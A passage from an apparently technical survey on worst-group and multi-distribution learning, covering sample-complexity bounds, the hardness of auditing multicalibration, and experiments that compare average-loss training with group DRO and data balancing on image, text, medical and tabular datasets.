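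This result holds even if the learner does unlimited computation between calls to the solver, but only if it can access the groups solely through those calls, because a written description of the class would reveal the planted groups. The result therefore doesn't show that multicalibration is computationally hard, or needs extra data, for intersections, small decision trees or any other class that a developer can write down, since an algorithm for such a class could use the description as well as the solver. The bound also weakens if the learner can make exponentially many calls, since it could then try every sign pattern. The maximum-cut proof uses explicitly described classes, but its conclusion depends on P ≠ NP and covers only the task of building a joint solver.

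### Checking can be harder than training

A regulator may need to measure the multicalibration error of a score that someone else trained. Okoroafor proves that for some explicitly described classes, even approximating this error to within a small constant percentage is NP-hard, although a solver for the groups runs in linear time. The proof assumes that no fast randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems. Training a multicalibrated score for the same classes takes only polynomial time.

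Kearns and colleagues' audit looks for one group with one unusual rate, so a solver for groups is enough. Here the regulator must choose a group and, at the same time, a sign for each score value, and this choice can again encode maximum cut. Training avoids the problem because the learner can choose a score whose error the fixed sign patterns can bound, whereas the regulator must assess whatever score it receives.

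With 100 possible score values, the fixed patterns let a regulator estimate the error to within a factor of 10, plus a small sampling error, using 256 solver calls. *Swap multicalibration* finds the worst group separately for each score value and adds up the results. It takes 200 calls, two for each value, but needs more data. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low result suggests that the ordinary error is low too, but the ordinary error may still be low when the result is high, because the swap error can be up to 100 times as large.

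## Proofs about how much data is needed

Even a developer with unlimited computing power has to collect examples. Suppose all the examples come from one source, and we want a yes-or-no classifier whose error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the best in its class. Up to a constant factor, Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the number of examples required as

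$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the developer will accept. Average-loss training achieves this. The $1/\epsilon^2$ is familiar from opinion polls, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The $d$ appears because training compares many models on the same examples, and in a richer class a bad model is more likely to look good by luck. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 400,000 examples, leaving out constants and $\delta$, as all the figures below do unless stated. If some model in the class makes no errors, about $d/\epsilon$ examples are enough, or 20,000. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the cases in between, up to constants.

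Now suppose there are $k$ sources, such as ten hospitals, and we want the error on the worst source to be within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. The obvious plan is to collect 400,000 examples from each hospital, which makes $dk/\epsilon^2$, or 4 million. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that about

$$\frac{d+k}{\epsilon^2}$$

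examples are enough, ignoring logarithms. That is 404,000 in total, only 1% more than for a single hospital. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), written at about the same time, reaches nearly the same bound by a different method.

The reduction in data depends on the learner being able to choose which source to sample next, based on what it has seen, and to return a randomised predictor. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it has to return one fixed model from the class, the number of samples needed can grow as $dk/\epsilon^2$, even with adaptive sampling. Roughly, a randomised predictor can mix models that do badly on different sources, so none of them has to do well on every source. Finding a single model that does may require comparing the models in the class on each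 source separately.

Learning a fixed predictor from outside the class, such as a combination of models, might still take fewer examples. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether this is possible in general, even with unlimited computation. When the same input is labelled the same way in every group, their method for producing fixed answers adds only about $k/\epsilon^2$ examples.

These proofs involve very large constants, so their formulas show how the data requirement grows but are a poor guide to how many examples to collect. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for a fixed model is $dk/(240{,}000\,\epsilon^2)$, and it applies only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.01. At $\epsilon=0.005$ the bound is 1,667 examples, while the formula without constants gives 400 million. With its stated settings, their algorithm uses at least 270 trillion examples at $\epsilon=0.05$.

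### How adaptive sampling saves data

Part of the saving comes from not oversampling easy sources. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, describe a case that we can simplify as follows. One of 100 sources needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each, and the other 89 need 10 each. Nobody knows in advance which is which, and examples from one source reveal nothing about another. A learner that fixes its sample sizes beforehand has to draw 1,000 from every source, or 100,000 in all. With three rounds it can do this instead:

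1. Draw 10 examples from every source (1,000 in total), which is enough for 89 of them.
2. Draw 90 more from each of the 11 that remain (990).
3. Draw 900 more from the last one (900).

The total is 2,890 samples, exactly the sum of what the sources need. A learner with only two rounds has to skip a step, so its best plan is to draw 100 samples from every source and then 900 more from the hard one, for a total of 10,900.

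The rest of the saving comes from training on several sources together. Suppose one model in the class makes no errors on any source. The learner trains on an equal mixture of all the sources until its average error is at most $\epsilon/2$. At most half of the sources can then have an error above $\epsilon$. The learner tests the model on each source, sets aside the sources where it passes, and trains again on a mixture of the rest. Ten sources take at most four rounds, and each round needs only one training set, shared by the remaining sources. This reduces the number of examples needed to about $(d+k)/\epsilon$.

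If no model is perfect, Zhang and colleagues use the game over group weights from the earlier reductions. For a given set of weights $w_i$, the learner needs only about $w_i(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples from source $i$, because a mistake about a source with a weight of 0.01 hardly changes the weighted average. The weights add up to one, so the total is about $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$. The $k$ term is needed to ensure accuracy at every possible set of weights.

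But the weights change from round to round. An earlier method drew fresh examples each round and needed about $d/\epsilon^4$ of them, or 160 million in our example. Zhang and colleagues keep the old examples and draw more only when some source's weight is at least twice its highest value at any earlier draw. They then draw more from every source whose weight has passed its own earlier high. The total number of examples therefore depends on the sum of each source's highest weight. If each of the ten sources held nearly all the weight at some point, this sum would be close to 10 and the saving would disappear.

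They prove that the sum grows only logarithmically. A source's weight takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight sources can have a weight of 1/8 at the same time, and the game lasts only about $\log(k)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so only a few sources can reach 1/4. A longer argument covers the smaller weights.

For ten sources and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\log(k)/\epsilon^2$ is 921 rounds, which would be impractical if each round meant asking hospitals for new records. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about $\sqrt k$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, for any $\epsilon$ and with the same number of examples. When a perfect model exists, three rounds are enough to reduce the number of examples from $dk/\epsilon$ to about $(d\sqrt k+k)/\epsilon$, though the full reduction takes about $\log k$ rounds. Without a perfect model, the best known single-round method still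 needs $dk/\epsilon^2$ examples.

### The cost of checking a model

The general bound allows the labels to be arbitrarily bad. Hanashiro and colleagues study a milder case, in which one rule in the class gives the more likely label for every input in every source. Each recorded label disagrees with that rule with a probability of at most $\eta$, which is below ½. If $\eta$ is fixed at, say, ¼, average-loss training on one source needs only about $d/\epsilon$ examples, the same rate as with perfect labels. For $k$ sources we might hope for $(d+k)/\epsilon$, but the true cost, up to logarithms, is

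$$\min\Big\{\frac d\epsilon+\frac k{\epsilon^2},\;\frac{dk}\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The first option shares data between sources and the second learns each source separately. For $d=1{,}000$ and ten sources, the formulas give:

| $\epsilon$ | One source | Ten sources, as hoped | Ten sources, true cost | Ten sources, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 20,200 | 24,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
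| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

At low precision the penalty is slight. It grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, until sharing saves nothing. (The proof of the lower bound covers only cases where $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ are both at least 40 million, so it establishes the rate of growth and not the figures in the table.)

The penalty comes from having to check models. With one source, a learner can find the model with the fewest errors without measuring any model's error rate. Two good models get mostly the same mislabelled examples wrong, so the noise largely cancels when we compare them on the same data, which makes $1/\epsilon$ possible.

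With several sources, the learner has to find out on which sources a model trained on the mixture has failed. If a quarter of a source's labels are wrong, the best rule has an error rate of 25%, and a model one percentage point worse has 26%. Detecting this gap of $\epsilon=0.01$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2=10{,}000$ examples from that source because, as in a poll, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The learner could instead train a good reference model for the source and compare the two models, but that takes $d/\epsilon$ examples and amounts to learning the source separately.

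No test can need fewer examples than the better of these two. In Hanashiro and colleagues' hard case with $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, one common input has a probability of 0.8 and 100 rare inputs have 0.002 each. Either the right answer is always "no", or it is "yes" for ten hidden rare inputs. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that always answers "no" has an error rate of 25% if "no" is always right and 26% otherwise. A learner with far fewer than $d/\epsilon=1{,}000$ examples sees most rare inputs at most once, and a single "yes" is weak evidence when so many labels are wrong.

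A method for learning $k$ sources can also be used to check a model on them. Running the method gives a reference model for each source, and any other model can then be checked against the reference with about $1/\epsilon$ more examples per source. So if checking $k$ sources takes many examples, learning them must too. Checking $k$ sources takes about $k$ times as many examples as checking one, because the fault could be in any of them.

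The same reasoning explains why the penalty disappears at either extreme. With perfect labels, distinguishing an error rate of zero from one of $\epsilon$ takes only $1/\epsilon$ examples. With arbitrary labels, training already requires $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, so adding $k/\epsilon^2$ for the checks makes little difference unless $k$ is large compared with $d$.

Matching the lowest possible error on each source is harder still if the noise varies and its level is unknown. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this requires at least on the order of $k\sqrt d/\epsilon$ examples. Their construction spreads a share $\epsilon$ of each source over $d$ rare inputs, and the learner gets useful evidence only when one of these inputs appears twice. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat takes about $\sqrt d$ rare examples, and each rare example takes about $1/\epsilon$ draws. The number of examples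 actually needed could be higher.

These results apply when the learner can give each source its own model. The learner could also give every source the same model, so learning one shared model cannot take less data, but nobody knows whether it takes more.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, show that the cost falls when some model does well everywhere. If $\nu$ is the lowest worst-source error in the class, about

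$$\frac{(d+k)(\nu+\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples are enough. In the ten-hospital example, $\nu=0.05$ reduces 404,000 examples to 40,400, and a perfect model reduces them to 20,200.

They also count the labels needed by a learner that has plenty of unlabelled examples, as may happen in cancer detection. The learner requests a label only where the models it has not yet ruled out disagree. If $\nu$ is at most $\epsilon/100$, the number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, multiplied by $d+k$ and a factor that depends on how quickly the disagreement shrinks. For larger $\nu$, a learner that returns a model from the class needs on the order of $k\nu/\epsilon^2$ labels, however it chooses them. Learning from one source has no such term. To decide which of several sources is worst, the learner has to measure error rates, which also depend on the inputs where the models agree.

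Clear differences between models or groups can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (Hanashiro and Jaillet, 2023) gives bounds that improve when the best model is much better than the others. Zhang and Zhou point out that this gap may be arbitrarily small, as it will be if the class contains near-copies of the best model. Nguyen and colleagues rely instead on a few groups having clearly higher losses than the rest. Their theory requires this for every model, but in experiments on practical problems they found that it held for models near the best one. Their algorithms also needed significantly fewer examples than the methods used for comparison.

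### Small groups in one population

So far, the learner could request an example from any source. Often the data come from the whole population instead, so a group that makes up 1% of it supplies about one example in a hundred. Measuring a model's error rate on that group to within about five percentage points requires around 400 of its members, and therefore around 40,000 examples overall. Training a separate model for the group to the same precision, with $d=1{,}000$, requires 400,000 members, and therefore 40 million examples overall.

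Multi-group learning can need even more data. In Okoroafor's bound of $(d_G+d_H)/\epsilon^2$ examples from the whole population, $\epsilon$ limits a group's excess loss multiplied by its share of that population. Keeping a 1% group's excess loss within 0.05 requires $\epsilon=0.0005$. If $d_G+d_H=1{,}000$, the formula gives 4 billion examples. The number is this large partly because the same $\epsilon$ also keeps the excess loss of any group with half the population within 0.001. Multicalibration adds a term of $1/\epsilon^3$, according to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026).

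*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) gives an error bound for rules that choose an action, such as a treatment, using past records. Part of the bound shrinks with a power of each group's sample size. If that power is ½, a group with 100 records adds ten times as much to this part as an equally weighted group with 10,000. The paper recommends collecting more data from minority groups or, if that is impossible, improving the statistical estimates for them.

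Tail averages have a similar problem, since the worst 1% of 10,000 examples is only 100. With the simple argument in *Gen-DFL* (2025), the number of examples needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$. A more careful analysis reduces this to $1/\alpha$, just as with the amount of computation.

In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) restate a bound of the more careful kind, which we can calculate from the training data. It applies to a randomised predictor and depends on how far training has moved the predictor from a mixture of models chosen before seeing the data. Suppose the KL divergence between the two is 5, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the tail average on 10,000 training examples is 0.2. If the tail is the worst 10%, the true tail average is at most 0.40 with 95% confidence. If it is the worst 1%, the bound is uninformative because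 it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

That bound treats every example separately. Atbir and colleagues prove new bounds for objectives that average the loss within each subgroup, then reweight the subgroups, within set limits, to make the overall loss as high as possible. Some of these bounds cover a single model drawn from the mixture of models, which is closer to what developers deploy. Their training algorithm minimises the bound, so it returns a model together with a guarantee. The subgroup bound becomes useless when every subgroup has only one example, so Atbir and colleagues prove a separate bound for that case.

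If losses have no upper limit, a few extreme examples can dominate the tail average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that minimising this average on the training data is statistically optimal even then, but that extreme losses can make the result unstable in finite samples.

### The largest gap over all groups

If we have no list of groups, we might try to measure the largest gap between any group's mean loss and the overall mean. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) proves that no method can estimate this gap reliably from a reasonable number of examples if all groups count equally, regardless of size. For example, suppose everyone in one population has a loss of 0, while in another, one person in a billion has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0. The largest gap is 0 in the first population and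 almost 1 in the second. But a sample of a million people from the second contains only zeros 99.9% of the time, which makes it identical to a sample from the first.

The problem becomes solvable if small groups count for less. Khani and colleagues multiply each group's gap by $p^s$, where $p$ is the group's share of the population and $s$ is between 0 and 1. They prove that on the order of

$$\frac1{\epsilon^{\,2+2/s}}$$

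examples are enough to estimate the largest weighted gap to within $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ this is 10,000 examples for $s=1$, a million for $s=\tfrac12$ and 10 billion for $s=\tfrac14$. Very small groups can't have a large weighted gap, so missing them does little harm, and larger groups supply enough examples to measure.

The calculation is quick even though it covers every possible group, because once the examples are sorted by loss, we only need to check groups made up of the highest-loss or lowest-loss examples, up to some cut-off. Auditing was hard because the groups had to have short descriptions. Here a group can be any set, including the people a classifier gets wrong, a group that Kearns and colleagues excluded as overfitting.

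For $s=\tfrac12$ the largest weighted gap is never more than the standard deviation of the losses, and never much less. Khani and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the variance of the losses during training. On datasets about crime, income, credit and reoffending, this could halve the variance with only a small increase in the average loss.

The standard deviation of the loss, $\sigma$, also limits how high the mean loss can be in groups that nobody has named. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, its mean loss is within $\sigma/\sqrt p$ of the overall mean. For a classifier with a 4% error rate, $\sigma$ is 0.196, so a group that makes up a quarter of the population has an error rate of at most 43%. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound on the gap is 1.96, which guarantees nothing because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

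## Experiments with classifiers

When the loss is convex, training on average loss with some set of group weights gives the same solution as minimising the worst group's loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, and developers mostly care about people who are not in the training data, so only experiments can show whether a different objective improves a real classifier. The first experiments favoured the worst-group objective by wide margins. Later work has narrowed most of these margins, largely because researchers tuned average-loss training more carefully.

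### Three datasets with misleading shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer:

- *Waterbirds* consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether their hair is blond or dark. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
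- *MultiNLI* consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a word like "never". In only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs does the second sentence contain such a word and still follow from the first.

Each combination of answer and feature is a group, which gives four, four and six groups. Sagawa and colleagues took standard networks already trained on general data (ResNet50 for images, BERT for text) and trained them further with each objective.

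With standard settings, the networks learned to classify almost every training example correctly. Training on average loss gave test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% in the worst group. The worst-group objective raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly, which fits the CelebA and MultiNLI results but not the Waterbirds result.

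The differences grew when the researchers used *regularisation* to keep the networks from fitting every training example. They tried two kinds. An *L2 penalty* adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the objective, and *early stopping* ends training after a few passes over the data. They raised the penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

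| Regularisation | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Worst group | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Worst group | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Worst group | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

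A strongly regularised network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, average-loss training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, compared with 97.5% for the worst-group objective. The 63-point gap on test data therefore arises partly because the penalty harmed average-loss training.

The comparison is fairer when each objective has its own best settings. Sagawa and colleagues also made this comparison, and worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

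Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from an adjustment for group size. Small groups tend to do much worse on test data than in training. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

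### Why weights lose their effect

Group weights hardly matter once a network fits every training example almost perfectly, because every group loss is close to zero. The objective is then almost the same for all such fits, even though they may differ greatly on new data. A network can classify most birds by the background and memorise the 240 exceptions (56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water) from incidental details of each photograph, but those details don't help it classify new waterbirds on land.

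Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so weights still have some influence, but it fades as training continues. Take one negative example at $x=-1$ and one positive example at $x=1$, and let the positive one count $v$ times. The model's score is $wx+b$, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. Once $w$ is fairly large, the total loss is approximately

$$v\,e^{-(w+b)}+e^{-(w-b)}.$$

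For a given $w$, this is lowest at $b=\tfrac12\ln v$, which puts the boundary between the two answers at

$$x=-\frac{\ln v}{2w}.$$

With $v=100$, the boundary is at −0.46 when $w=5$, at −0.23 when $w=10$ and at −0.02 when $w=100$. A larger $w$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing $w$, and the boundary moves back to the midpoint, where it would have been without weights. An L2 penalty stops $w$ from growing, which preserves some of the shift.

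The same thing happens with more examples and more features. If a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary of the hard-margin support vector machine. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also holds for realistic networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes over the data there was no clear relationship. Models with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test answers on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The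 figures aren't fully comparable, because each weighting's answer was a majority vote of nine models, which removes some of the randomness.)

Weights had little effect even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the network could memorise those too. An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, as we would expect, since it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a weight therefore depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weights matter early in training and that their effect then fades.

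The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. In the two-example model, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-w}$, so $w$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes over the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. Weights can therefore still affect a network trained for an ordinary length of time. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights also affect how fast a linear model converges on data it can classify perfectly.

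### Balancing the data

Removing examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them, because it changes which examples the network fits. When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse this.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested two ways to balance the groups. *Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. *Resampling* keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each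 five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Resampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Worst group | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Average-loss training did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, probably because the search over settings was wider. The advantage of the worst-group objective shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but only from 11 to 10 on MultiNLI.

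Subsampling came within two points of the worst-group objective on average and took 5 minutes per pass over its smaller dataset instead of 39. MultiNLI was again the exception, with the worst-group objective beating every other method by more than eight points. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that balancing failed there, apparently because it emphasised the rarest group so much that the others did worse. Equal group weights were also far from the best weights in the example with six points.

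The method of choosing the final model mattered more than the training objective. Idrissi and colleagues picked the settings and the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they picked by average accuracy instead, the mean in the last column fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for average-loss training and from 80.5% to 65.6% for the worst-group objective. Average-loss training with selection by worst-group accuracy therefore beat worst-group training with selection by average accuracy. Group labels are most valuable for this selection step, which requires them only for the held-out examples.

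A developer without group labels for the training data can try to guess which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong many times over. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, its mean was 74.1%, barely above average-loss training, and each pass took almost twice as long. Drawing equally often from each *class*, such as blond and dark hair, also needs no group labels, and it reached 76.2%.

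*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that using less data can produce a better support vector machine when the features have heavy tails, so that extreme values are fairly common. A support vector machine's boundary depends on a few extreme examples, and a larger group will usually contain more of them. Cutting every group to the same size removes the larger group's advantage.

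### When average-loss training is already best for every group

We saw earlier that, under some conditions, the two objectives give the worst-off group the same training loss. Singh and colleagues state these conditions exactly. The groups must not overlap, though intersections such as "women over 60" can replace groups that do. The theorem then has two conditions:

- *The features reveal the group.* For each group $g$, the model class contains a function $A_g(x)$ that equals 1 for the group's members in the training data and 0 for everyone else.
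- *The class can combine models.* If $f$, $f'$ and $A$ are in the class, so is the model $A(x)f'(x)+(1-A(x))f(x)$, which uses $f'$ where $A(x)=1$ and $f$ where $A(x)=0$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $f$ has the lowest average loss in the class, but some other model $f'$ has a lower loss on group $g$. By the second condition, the class also contains the model that uses $f'$ for members of $g$ and $f$ for everyone else. Its average loss is

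$$L(f)-\frac{n_g}{n}\big(L_g(f)-L_g(f')\big),$$

which is lower than $L(f)$. But $f$ already had the lowest average loss, so no such $f'$ can exist.

Every group therefore has the lowest loss that any model in the class could give it. This minimises the largest group loss and any other aggregator that never falls when a group's loss rises. One call to an average-loss solver is enough, whereas the general reduction might need hundreds.

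A decision tree of unlimited depth satisfies the second condition, because it can split on the group first. Large neural networks satisfy it approximately. Linear models do not satisfy it, because adding a group indicator to a linear regression gives each group its own intercept but not its own slopes.

The first condition can hold for part of a group. If some function in the class picks out 80% of a group's members and nobody else, average-loss training does as well on those 80% as the group's own best model. The features don't need to reveal the group if knowing the group wouldn't improve a prediction already based on the features, and the model makes the best possible prediction for every input.

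Singh and colleagues tested the result on 36 tabular datasets of 299 to 378,817 records, always including the group as a feature. They compared average-loss training with the repeated-retraining method of Diana and colleagues for five types of model. Failing to find a difference with an ordinary statistical test doesn't show that there is none, so they used tests that start by assuming one. For all five types, they could rule out that worst-group accuracy on held-out data, averaged over the datasets, was a percentage point or more lower with average-loss training than with repeated retraining.

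Two of the five types of classifier were linear, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. On many of these datasets, the groups presumably need much the same rule. With cross-entropy in place of accuracy and a margin of 0.01, the result held for random forests, neural networks and one of the linear models, but not for logistic regression or decision trees of depth 8. Singh and colleagues could also show that, on the training data, the two objectives gave worst-group accuracies within one point of each other for trees of depths 8 and 4, but they could not show this for depth 2.

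With neural networks, the models trained to minimise worst-group loss often had a higher worst-group loss on the training data than the models trained to minimise average loss. An exact solver would have found a worst-group loss at least as low, so these results probably reflect failures of optimisation. A developer who uses repeated retraining on a network might therefore lose accuracy for every group.

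The theorem does not cover groups that depend on the right answer. In Waterbirds, the background is visible in the photograph, but the group also depends on the type of bird, so a model that could tell the group of a new image would already have solved the task. A large network can still memorise the group of every training image, so average-loss training reaches nearly zero loss in each group, as the theorem predicts. The failure appears only on new images, and the theorem concerns only training loss. Strong regularisation prevents memorisation, and the two objectives can then produce different models. Singh and colleagues note that Martinez and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern: the objectives gave only slightly different results except where the labels helped to define the groups.

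### When robust objectives only count errors

Some robust objectives cannot change which classifier is best. As we saw earlier, when the loss is the error count, the model with the fewest errors also has the lowest tail average. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that this "collapse" extends to a much wider set of objectives.

The reason is that the error count is either 0 or 1 for each example, so a single number, the error rate $r$, determines the whole distribution of losses. Any summary of that distribution is then a function of $r$. The tilted loss over individual examples, for instance, is

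$$\frac1t\log\big(1-r+r\,e^{t}\big),$$

which rises with $r$ for every positive $t$. The median loss is 0 if $r$ is at most ½ and 1 otherwise, so it never falls as $r$ rises. A model with the fewest errors therefore minimises both. The same is true of several families of distributionally robust objectives in which an adversary reweights individual examples. Minimising the variance of the loss is different, because the variance is $r(1-r)$, which is zero for a model that is always right and also for one that is always wrong.

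Objectives that use known groups do not reduce to the overall error rate in this way. If two groups of equal size have error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 under one model and 0.2 and 0.2 under another, the overall error rate is 0.2 for both models, but minimising the worst-group error rate selects the second.

Developers train with surrogate losses, which can take many values, so the argument does not carry over directly. Holland finds conditions for yes-or-no classification under which objectives like the tilted loss still reduce to minimising errors when applied to a surrogate. Methods that push the training loss back up when it gets too low can avoid this. In his tests on image classifiers, these methods balanced accuracy, average surrogate loss and the size of the parameters well.

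A robust objective over individual examples may thus improve a classifier's predicted probabilities while barely changing which classes it predicts, as in Levy and colleagues' experiments on digits.

### Comparisons on medical and tabular data

Researchers built Waterbirds to contain a strong shortcut. Datasets not designed this way give a better idea of what developers can usually expect.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (*MEDFAIR*, 2023) compared 11 training methods on ten collections of medical images, ranging in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They trained more than 7,000 models and grouped patients by age, sex, race and skin type. Their main measure was the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Average-loss training left gaps between groups on most datasets, but none of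 the other methods, including group DRO and resampling, did significantly better on the worst group's AUC, the gap between groups or the overall AUC.

The test compared the methods' average ranks across datasets, so it could easily miss a small improvement. One method, which averages the parameters from many points in training and uses no group labels, ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC. The selection rule had a clearer effect, as in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. In *MEDFAIR*, choosing among average-loss models by their worst-group AUC significantly improved that measure without significantly lowering overall AUC.

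Experiments on hospital records gave similar results. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied five prediction tasks, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, using databases of up to 212,140 patients. They tried training separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group results, and several versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these did better than minimising average loss on all the data, either overall or for any group. In one exception, balanced sampling made the predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients.

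When the groups were age bands, the robust objectives worsened predictions of death, especially for younger patients. The death rate was 4.1% for ages 75 to 89 and 0.6% for ages 30 to 44. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a cross-entropy of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. The worst-group objective therefore concentrates on older patients even if the model already predicts their outcomes as well as possible. The version that did the least harm subtracted an estimate of this baseline from each group's loss. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping particular groups may require more data about them, or less noisy data.

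For tabular data, the type of model can matter more than the objective. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight datasets about subjects such as income, diabetes and crime. Ordinary tree-based models, which minimise average loss, matched or beat the robust and fairness-enhancing methods in worst-group accuracy. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, was significantly better than group DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy. One robust method and one fairness-enhancing method each did better than the tree-based models on a single dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant.

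Gardner and colleagues applied the robust losses only to neural networks, because those losses require a model that training can adjust smoothly. This means neither their results nor their running times separate the effect of the objective from that of the model. They completed 12,000 XGBoost runs in one day of processor time, or about 7 seconds each. Training neural networks with a robust objective took 58 days of GPU time for 3,250 runs, or about 26 minutes each. Most of that difference probably comes from the networks, since the group DRO update adds little computation to an ordinary training step.

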